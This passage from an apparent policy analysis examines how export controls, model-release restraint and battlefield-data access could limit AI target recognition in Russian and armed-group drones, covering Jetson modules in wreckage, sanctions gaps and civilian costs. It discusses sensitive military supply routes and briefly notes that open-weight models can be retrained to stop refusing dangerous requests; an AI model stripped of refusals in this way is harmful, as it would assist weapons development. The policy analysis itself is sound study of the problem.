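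A maker's headquarters also does not show who sold the part to Russia. Bondar calls China the main channel for Western chips since 2022, and The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The estimate dates from 2024 and covers weapons of all kinds, so the share for drone computers may differ. If it is roughly right, the Chinese government could cut off far more of Russia's supply than the 9 percent that Chinese firms make. American firms have the most influence over the first sale, but the part may change hands several times before it reaches Russia.

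India is a smaller channel. Its companies can legally sell Russia goods that Western governments restrict, and Bondar cites reports of servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. These data-centre servers could help Russia train a vision model, but they are too large for a drone to carry.

The count shows which parts Russian engineers use when they can get them, but not how badly they would miss the American ones. Civilian developers faced a milder version of that problem in July 2026, when Nvidia raised the price of its robot computers. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion among robotics developers, several recommended Chinese boards, some with their own AI accelerators and prices from about $200. Others replied that Nvidia was still the safest choice, and that software written for its chips would have to be rewritten for anything else. These are the opinions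 of a few people on a forum, but Russian engineers would have to do the same rewriting. Losing Nvidia's computers would probably slow their work on target recognition and reduce performance without ending the work.

Export controls might hinder terminal guidance even less. Following a marked target takes much less computing than finding one, and The Fourth Law's whole guidance module costs less than any Jetson Orin. Controls on products like the Jetson therefore mainly affect drones that find their own targets.

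### Nvidia's Jetson Orin

The Jetson Orin is a family of small computers that Nvidia sells for robots. In its announcement of the next low-cost model, Nvidia (2026) lists cleaning robots, vision systems, and delivery and inspection drones as uses, and says more than 3 million developers have built on its robotics technology. Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already uses a Jetson Orin Nano on its drones. A delivery drone that looks for a clear spot in a garden does much the same computing as an attack drone that looks for a truck, so Nvidia could hardly make the board too weak for attack drones while keeping it useful for delivery.

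Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* gives the list prices before and after July 2026. The developer kit for the Orin Nano, one of the cheapest Jetson models, rose from $249 to $399 and now costs more than an entire early Molniya drone. The stronger Orin NX with 16 GB of memory rose from $599 to $999 for buyers of a thousand or more.

Bondar's data include Orin developer kits from a Shahed-136 and a V2U, and an older Jetson from a ZALA reconnaissance drone. A developer kit is made for engineers to try out the product. Finding one in a weapon suggests that somebody bought in small quantities, as a student or start-up would, though dealers can also collect kits and sell them in bulk. Meduza reported that Molniyas recovered in Zaporizhzhia also carried Orin modules. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson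 Orin* reports that a Ukrainian major general listed an Orin among the parts of the MS001, an upgraded Shahed that also carries a thermal camera and a radio modem.

In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported an Orin in a much more expensive weapon, the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile that Russia launches from aircraft. The service said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, explains that the service published 35 parts from several Russian weapons together. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) mistakenly attributes all 35 to the missile, although its list includes a camera from the Geran-4, a jet-powered drone. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* describes the same camera as the basis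 of the missile's vision system. That description is probably wrong, but the error does not affect the evidence that the missile contained an Orin.

The date of manufacture is the most useful detail for judging export controls. Dovhaniuk and The Insider both give March 2025, from the intelligence service's catalogue. HotHardware writes that the maker packaged the processor in October 2025. A processor packaged in October cannot be in a module finished the previous March, so one of the dates is wrong. Either way, the module left the factory more than three years after the invasion and the first sweeping restrictions, so it didn't come from pre-war stock. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022, a year before it released this model. If March 2025 is right, the module went from the factory to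 Russia, into a missile and on to Ukrainian investigators in 17 months or less.

Nvidia responded that Jetsons are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that many resellers offer used ones. "We cannot track products after they are sold," a spokesperson said in a statement that HotHardware reprinted. The spokesperson added that Nvidia would act against any customer found breaking US export rules.

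The second-hand market could easily account for the modules in one missile or a handful of test drones. It is a less convincing explanation for a module that was at most 17 months old, and would be even less convincing if Russia began using the modules in large numbers. If every Molniya carried an Orin, the reported launch rate of about 2,200 a month would use about 26,000 modules a year, and someone would probably have to buy most of them new. Nvidia may be unable to track a module through resales, but it or its distributors may well know the first buyer.

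### What the controls cover

US law already forbids almost any sale of a Jetson to Russia without a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom jointly keep a list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies them by customs code. Processors and memory chips are in the top tier, and processing units, cameras and drone parts are in lower tiers. Complete drones are not on the list. Every listed item needs a US licence for export to Russia or Belarus, according to Thompson Hine's *US, UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023).

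The shared list mainly helps exporters and banks identify orders to check closely. The legal restrictions go much further. BakerHostetler's *Current State Of US Export Controls* (2025) describes a licence requirement for everything on the main US control list, for more than 2,600 other kinds of commercial and industrial goods, and for anything under US export rules that is going to a Russian military user. BIS added 522 kinds of commercial and industrial goods in June 2024 alone.

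The Jetson is probably on the main control list because it can encrypt data, a reason unrelated to AI. A reply in *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, puts an older industrial Jetson in class 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. If the Orin is in the same class, sellers can ship it to most countries without a licence but need one for Russia, with narrow exceptions for some mass-market goods. *AGX Xavier and Orin Export Information* states that the Orin modules fall outside the American arms-export rules. HotHardware writes that US rules do not typically bar low-power hardware of this kind, which is true of exports to most countries but not to Russia.

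Older international agreements cover much less of what a cheap drone needs. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia but not China, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Each member decides on its own licences. Many entries on the US control list come from Wassenaar's, according to the eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations. Wassenaar's dual-use list covers drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight for at least an hour, or half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. Most FPV drones run out of battery sooner. Many thermal cameras are on the list, while ordinary colour cameras and small computers are not. A drone or guidance module designed for military use belongs on the separate weapons list, whatever it costs.

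The Missile Technology Control Regime, which has 35 members, covers missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km, with the strictest controls on those that can also carry 500 kg. This includes long-range attack drones like the Shahed but not an FPV drone with a range of 20 km. The regime's thresholds are based on range and payload, so adding target recognition to a short-range drone does not bring it under the regime.

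China belongs to neither group and has its own rules. Since 2023 it has required licences to export certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and it bars the export of civilian drones that the seller knows are for military use. The drone rules do not name small general-purpose computers. China's rules would matter most for the main supply route if it applied them strictly to sales that end up in Russia, but the steady flow of parts suggests that it does not.

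| Control | Low-cost computer | Camera | Finished guidance module | Complete drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU sanctions on Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared list of priority goods | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a drone part or processing unit | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Many thermal cameras | If designed for military use | If military, or able to fly long enough |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | No | Rarely | If it can fly at least 300 km |
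| China's drone rules | No | Some thermal cameras | Not by name | If the seller knows it is for military use |

Only the measures against Russia clearly cover a cheap computer, and they apply because of who the buyer is. No measure in the table stops a shop from selling the same board to an unknown customer in an unsanctioned country.

### New measures in 2026

The EU has increasingly targeted companies as well as goods. Its 20th sanctions package named suppliers in China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to EUbusiness's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. It was also the first package to use a legal tool against countries whose exporters systematically pass EU goods on to Russia.

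The 21st package followed on 23 July 2026 and extended the export bans to drone-specific aviation equipment (Arendt, *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia*). It included 37 new listings of people and companies linked to long-range drones, and tightened limits on dual-use goods for another 51 entities (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, *21st package of sanctions*). In November the European Commission proposed a 22nd package, which would cover military suppliers (Murdoch, 2026, *EU's new sanctions proposal takes aim at Russian war funding*) and third countries that help Russia evade the sanctions (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia*).

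This change of emphasis fits the evidence from the wreckage. Selling a Jetson to Russia was already illegal when the one in the missile was made, so another ban on the product would have changed nothing. Naming the dealers can help, at least until Russia finds new ones.

The United States took a similar step in September 2025, when it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, but it suspended the rule six weeks later. According to BakerHostetler, the rule is due to return on 9 November 2026.

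### Denying an army and denying a small group

An army at war needs a steady supply, while an armed group may need only a few dozen units once. An export control that badly hurts the army can therefore hardly affect the armed group.

Suppose that a control stops nine out of ten attempted purchases. An army that wants 26,000 modules a year would get about 2,600, enough for tests and special operations but not for ordinary use. An armed group that wants 25 modules, one for each drone in an attack the size of the one at Gao in Mali, needs a single order to succeed. If it tries ten times, its chance of at least one success is:

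1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

To push that below 10 percent, the control would have to stop 99 out of 100 purchases. Raising the price somewhat would not help much either, because the 25 modules would cost about $10,000 at the current price of the Orin Nano developer kit.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well export controls work against an army and understates how well they work against a small group. A state can pay far above the list price, buy through its intelligence services, and redesign its drones around other chips. A small group can't easily do any of this, and every failed attempt may lead the police to it. But hardware isn't what holds most armed groups back, and a group with 25 Jetsons would still have to get the software working.

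### Ways to tighten control, and what they would cost

If a recovered part still has its serial number, the maker or its distributor can look up the first buyer, and investigators can ask that buyer where the part went. This tracing puts almost no burden on civilian robotics, because it affects only companies whose products turn up in weapons. It works best against an army, which leaves a lot of wreckage, while an armed group's 25 drones would leave few serial numbers to follow. Tracing also begins only after the parts have reached a weapon, and it may close one dealer while others stay open.

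Checking customers before a sale could prevent some module exports. Much of the responsibility now lies with the buyer. Nvidia's *Export Regulations*, the page where customers look up a product's legal classification, states that the user is responsible for obeying the law. Sellers could ask anyone who orders hundreds of boards who they are, what they are building and whether they will resell. Few honest companies would object, and an army's suppliers would find it harder to buy in bulk. But a group's order for 25 boards looks much like a university laboratory's. Checking every buyer would close that gap, but if each of Nvidia's 3 million developers spent ten minutes on a check, it would take half a million hours in total.

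The price rise of July 2026 gives some idea of how broad restrictions would affect civilian users. Members of the robotics forum worried about students and hobbyists, and one pointed out that a buyer can absorb the increase on one robot but not on two hundred. A fleet of that size using the Orin NX would now cost $80,000 more. Several members had already moved part of their work to other boards. If American products became slow to obtain as well as more expensive, more customers would turn to Chinese makers, to whom American customer checks don't apply.

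Device-level safeguards would build the check into the computer. A board could stay locked until its owner registered it, or it could contact the manufacturer regularly and shut down if someone had reported it stolen or diverted. Registration would be a small burden, but it would do little about boards that change hands later. Regular contact would be more effective, since a drone built to fly without a radio link has no connection in flight. But many civilian robots also work without a connection, so a farm robot in a remote field or an inspection drone inside a tunnel could stop working too. Companies would also have to trust the manufacturer not to disable their machines by mistake, and the shutdown system would attract hackers. Neither safeguard would affect boards already on the market.

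Controls on finished guidance modules would do the least damage to civilian robotics. Many companies need a computer that recognises objects, but hardly any civilian customer needs one that locks onto an object and steers an aircraft into it. Governments would also have far fewer sales to watch, because there are few known makers. The controls would do little against Russia, which makes its own modules, but more against armed groups, which mostly lack the people to build them. Regulators would have to define the modules carefully, because sports drones that follow a cyclist use similar tracking software. A definition based on the final dive into the target would work better than one based on tracking.

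Much of this would depend on Ukraine, where several companies make such modules. Ukraine almost entirely stopped exporting its own weapons after the 2022 invasion, but in September 2025 Zelenskyy announced controlled exports. Ukrainian manufacturers want foreign customers because the state can't afford everything they can make. But if a crate of modules went missing from a foreign army's warehouse, it could equip an armed group for months. Ukraine could require buyers to account for each module by serial number, and manufacturers could lock each one to the customer's own drones, neither of which would affect a company that builds delivery robots.

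## What restricting the release of vision models could change

Dealers and customs officers have some chance of stopping a computer board, because somebody has to manufacture, ship and sell it. A vision model is a file, and once its developer has published it, anyone can copy it for free and nobody can recall the copies. A small version of YOLOv5, the family of models that Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses, takes up about 14 megabytes, roughly as much as a few phone photos. Restrictions on models therefore have to apply before release to have much effect.

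### Small vision models and large language models

Arguments about "open models" in war often treat object detectors such as YOLOv5 and large language models such as Llama as the same thing. YOLOv5 finds objects in pictures, and its standard versions have between about 2 million and 87 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Llama models, from the American company Meta, have between a billion and several hundred billion parameters. They produce text, and people use them to write code, make plans and search documents. Both families are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

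Small vision models are already used in the war, and not only on the V2U. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on public vision software because it shortens development and keeps costs down on drones they expect to lose.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Bondar writes that Russia builds practical applications, some of them military, on Western models such as Llama and Mistral and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an earlier study by Bondar, makes much the same point in its summary, but its main text relies mostly on evidence from the civilian job market. More than a third of Russian vacancies in AI mention software that lets a language model search a collection of documents, and start-ups and research groups favour open-weight models. Bondar infers from this that the armed forces "will likely"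 use the same tools. The inference is reasonable, since the models are free to download and sanctions can't prevent it, but it doesn't show how much the Russian army uses language models today.

On a nine-step scale of technical readiness, Russian military authors place their side's language processing at 1 to 3, which means early research, and its analysis of images and sound at 6 to 9, close to or already in practical use. Language software could help commanders with paperwork, since preparing and approving documents takes up more than 55 percent of their time in planning and running operations. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out the important details, and its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labour by about 99 percent. Operators can use a location from an intercepted call to send a reconnaissance drone to the right area, but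 a person or a vision model still has to find the target there.

None of Bondar's four case studies of Russian drones and their makers describes a language model choosing targets in flight. Somebody may have tried it, but the size of these models makes them awkward to run on a cheap drone. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory, twice what an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano has. Developers can compress a model until it fits, but it will still process each image much more slowly than a small detector does. A rule written for language models could therefore have no effect on the software in attack drones.

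### What a withheld release would remove

If a research group withholds a new vision model, other people lose only the difference between that model and the best one they can still get. For today's small models, that difference is slight. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of public models on military footage. Withdrawing one family would leave seven, and people who had already downloaded the eighth would keep their copies. Further training on public drone pictures also improved the best aerial score, so a user with the right pictures can make up for having an older model.

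Training a small model also takes little computation. By a rough estimate, training one from scratch takes about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 100 million times fewer than the 10²⁶ threshold that a short-lived US rule of 2025 set for controlling the most powerful models. Adapting an existing model takes even less, and the high-school study *AegisBench* built its rescue detectors this way.

Russia also has its own tools. CSIS describes Platform-GNS, a Russian software package that covers every stage from preparing images to testing the finished model and requires no programming. Defence companies and educational institutions get it free, and one version specialises in recognising ground targets from the air. Russian engineers might want a new Western model, but they could continue their work without it.

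Much terminal guidance, including that of Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones, does not need a recognition model, so restricting the release of vision models would have little effect on it.

A restriction would, however, affect many civilians. Software that finds a person in drone footage is as useful to a rescue team as to an attacker. Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for the military, according to CSIS. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells civilian drones whose IRRA software looks for faults in energy infrastructure, hot spots in fires and the edges of floods. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over the final approach. Bondar thinks the two are the same software. The evidence is slim, since it consists of a similar name and one interview,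 but the overlap is plausible because both jobs involve picking out small objects from the air. If Western laboratories stopped publishing such models, rescue teams and inspection companies would lose them, while ZALA could keep training on its own customers' pictures.

### Joseph Redmon's withdrawal

Joseph Redmon, the lead author of the first YOLO paper in 2015, wrote in his 2018 report on the third version that he hoped most people used computer vision for harmless things, such as counting zebras in a national park. He also worried about the military's funding of the field. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military applications and its effects on privacy.

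Other researchers published a fourth version that April, and the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June. If the reports about the V2U are right, Russia's most autonomous cheap drone runs YOLOv5, which came out four months after Redmon's announcement and without his help.

His withdrawal doesn't fully test whether restraint works, because his earlier models were already public with almost no conditions on their use. Even if he had kept the first YOLO to himself, the delay would probably have been short, since another team published SSD, a detector of comparable speed, about six months after it. A norm that most laboratories followed would have more effect than one person's decision, but so many groups can train a small detector that one of them would probably publish anyway.

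Norms against release may work better for data than for whole models. Liezenga and colleagues published scores showing how well public models perform, but withheld the military footage that would improve those models.

### The case for holding back future models

All this assumes that the next public model will be much like the last. Armed groups find onboard recognition hard because they lack labelled images and people who can make the parts work together, but a future model could remove either obstacle.

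CSIS describes a trend toward models that learn from smaller datasets, which speeds up development even when pictures of a particular target are scarce. Developers can already adapt sound recognition quickly. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and then updates every station remotely. If a vision model needed ten pictures of a vehicle instead of thousands, new camouflage might protect that vehicle for days instead of months. Small groups would also have much less labelling to do.

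Better generalisation, meaning good performance on scenes unlike the training pictures, could matter even more. The best unmodified public model scored 18.7 on Liezenga and colleagues' aerial test. If a public model scored 60, and did so in snow and at dusk as well as in sunshine, guarding Ukraine's collection of battlefield pictures would give much less protection, because attackers could do without it.

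Language models could make integration easier without running on the drone, because they can help people write and check ordinary software. The developers of Platform-GNS planned to add them in 2025 and 2026 as assistants for engineers. This help would probably matter more to an armed group than to an army, which already employs engineers. The company that runs a hosted assistant can block dangerous requests, but anyone with the skills can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing them.

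Developers cannot undo a release, but they can still publish a model after waiting six months. This is a good reason to delay a model that is far ahead of the public alternatives, but a poor one if similar models are already available.

Developers could measure that gap before release by testing the new model and its public rivals, without further training, on aerial military footage absent from their training data. Ukraine's Avengers team already keeps a separate set of images for testing and could run these tests without sharing the images. A jump from 18.7 to 60 would justify delaying the release or limiting access to vetted users, but a gain of two or three points would not.

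Delaying the release of vision models would also harm some people. *AegisBench* found that today's rescue detectors can miss almost everyone at night, and a model that generalised well could save some of those people. Ukraine's small companies depend on public software in a war against a larger state. Giving vetted users access could reduce these harms, but someone would have to decide who qualified.

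### Battlefield images as a point of control

Collections of labelled military pictures are easier to guard than models, because few organisations have them and hardly any civilian needs them. Ukraine lets companies use its collection without giving them a copy. According to CSIS, a drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flight altitude, then train its model inside the defence ministry's protected environment. In January 2026 Ukraine gave its defence companies another secure place to train and test their software, the Dataroom, which uses technology from the American company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*).

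Ukraine next let foreign partners train AI on its battlefield data, under a March Cabinet resolution, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that allies could train models on constantly updated data without receiving sensitive material, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports that Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain on 24 August.

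According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had never let a foreign country use the platform on which it develops its own models. This is why British officials called their access a world first despite the earlier announcements.

That platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled frames. At 30 frames a second, that is only about 46 hours of video, so the value of the frames lies in how they were selected and labelled. By comparison, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. If a private company can get that much footage, raw video is no longer scarce, and control depends on who has good labels.

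British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the pictures, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. It particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable, so jamming is influencing what a country outside the war wants from the data.

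Limits on where trained models may go would matter more than the ban on downloading pictures. The pictures stay in Ukraine's system, but a model has to leave it if a drone is to use it. Each company that takes a model out adds another place it could leak from, and an enemy could recover it from a crashed drone. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) starts with pilot projects, promises further arrangements within months, and "does not create legally binding obligations".

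The possible uses are already broad. In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, a defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain is considering the data for decision support and target identification. But according to Antoniuk, the first product is due at a British defence site, where it is meant to guard against "protestors" as well as people gathering intelligence. It could later be used at airports, prisons and railways.

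Restricting access to Ukrainian images does little to slow Russia, which has its own. CSIS reports that in 2025 the Russian defence ministry began building a database of drone footage that is then used to train AI. Each video is tied to the operator's personal number, which makes results harder to falsify. An armed group has no comparable source. It could collect war videos from social media, but would have to select and label them itself.

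### Finished software, licences and hosted services

Finished targeting software deserves more protection than a general model, because anyone who obtains it also gets the results of the training and integration. The encryption that Ukrainian companies use hinders copying more than it hinders the reuse of a captured module. The VGI-9 system therefore also requires a PIN before each mission, so someone who captures the drone without the PIN cannot use its targeting function. This does not protect the system if a soldier sells the PIN together with the module.

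Licences mainly influence people who fear a lawsuit. The licence that Ultralytics now uses for YOLOv5 permits military use, but anyone who distributes a product built on the model must share the source code. Companies that want to keep their code secret can buy a different licence from Ultralytics. A law-abiding manufacturer of encrypted guidance modules would normally have to do so, which gives Ultralytics some influence over such companies. Llama's terms forbid military use, although Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors in November 2024. If Bondar is right that Russia adapts Llama for its military, the ban has not prevented the military use that Western governments would most want to prevent.

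A company that runs a vision model on its own computers has more control over its use than one that releases the model, because it can check customers, refuse requests and close accounts. But a drone that has lost its link cannot reach a hosted model, so the company can control only how the model is used for preparation on the ground.

Users can get around a block as well. Russian authorities banned the chat service Discord in 2024, although Russian units were using it to share live drone video. According to CSIS, many soldiers kept using it through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. As a supplier, Anthropic could still ask the Pentagon to rule out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons. The government refused, then designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). But a developer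 whose model is already on other people's computers can no longer withhold it.

The points of control compare roughly as follows:

| Point of control | Effect on Russia | Effect on an armed group | Burden on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of today's small models | Almost none | Little | High |
| Weights of a much better future model | Some delay | Possibly large | High |
| Military image collections | Little | Large for target recognition | Low |
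| Finished targeting software | Little | Large | Low |
| Licences | Almost none | Almost none | Low |
| Hosted services | Some, on the ground | Some, on the ground | Low |
| Publication norms | Short delay | Short delay | Moderate |

### What the law covers

Current AI law hardly applies to the models that run on cheap drones. The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition software to farmers and to an army, the Act covers only the civilian use.

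The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for many openly released models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply these duties to models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, images or video. A small detector takes about a hundred-thousandth as many operations to train and produces only boxes and labels.

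The United States has mostly favoured open release. Its export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can download without restriction. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. The 2025 rule with the 10²⁶ threshold exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department announced within four months that it would withdraw the rule. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

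Russia proposed an AI law in March 2026 that would require developers to build and train their systems inside the country. The draft exempts defence and security uses, according to Bondar.

Thresholds based on computing power make some sense for large language models, whose abilities tend to grow with the computing that goes into them. They would miss a small vision model however good it became at finding vehicles from the air. A law meant to slow onboard autonomy would have to require direct tests of that ability, such as the kind of trial that Avengers could run. The first developers whose models exceeded the limit might well be those who build search-and-rescue software, because they work hardest on finding small objects in aerial pictures and often publish their results.
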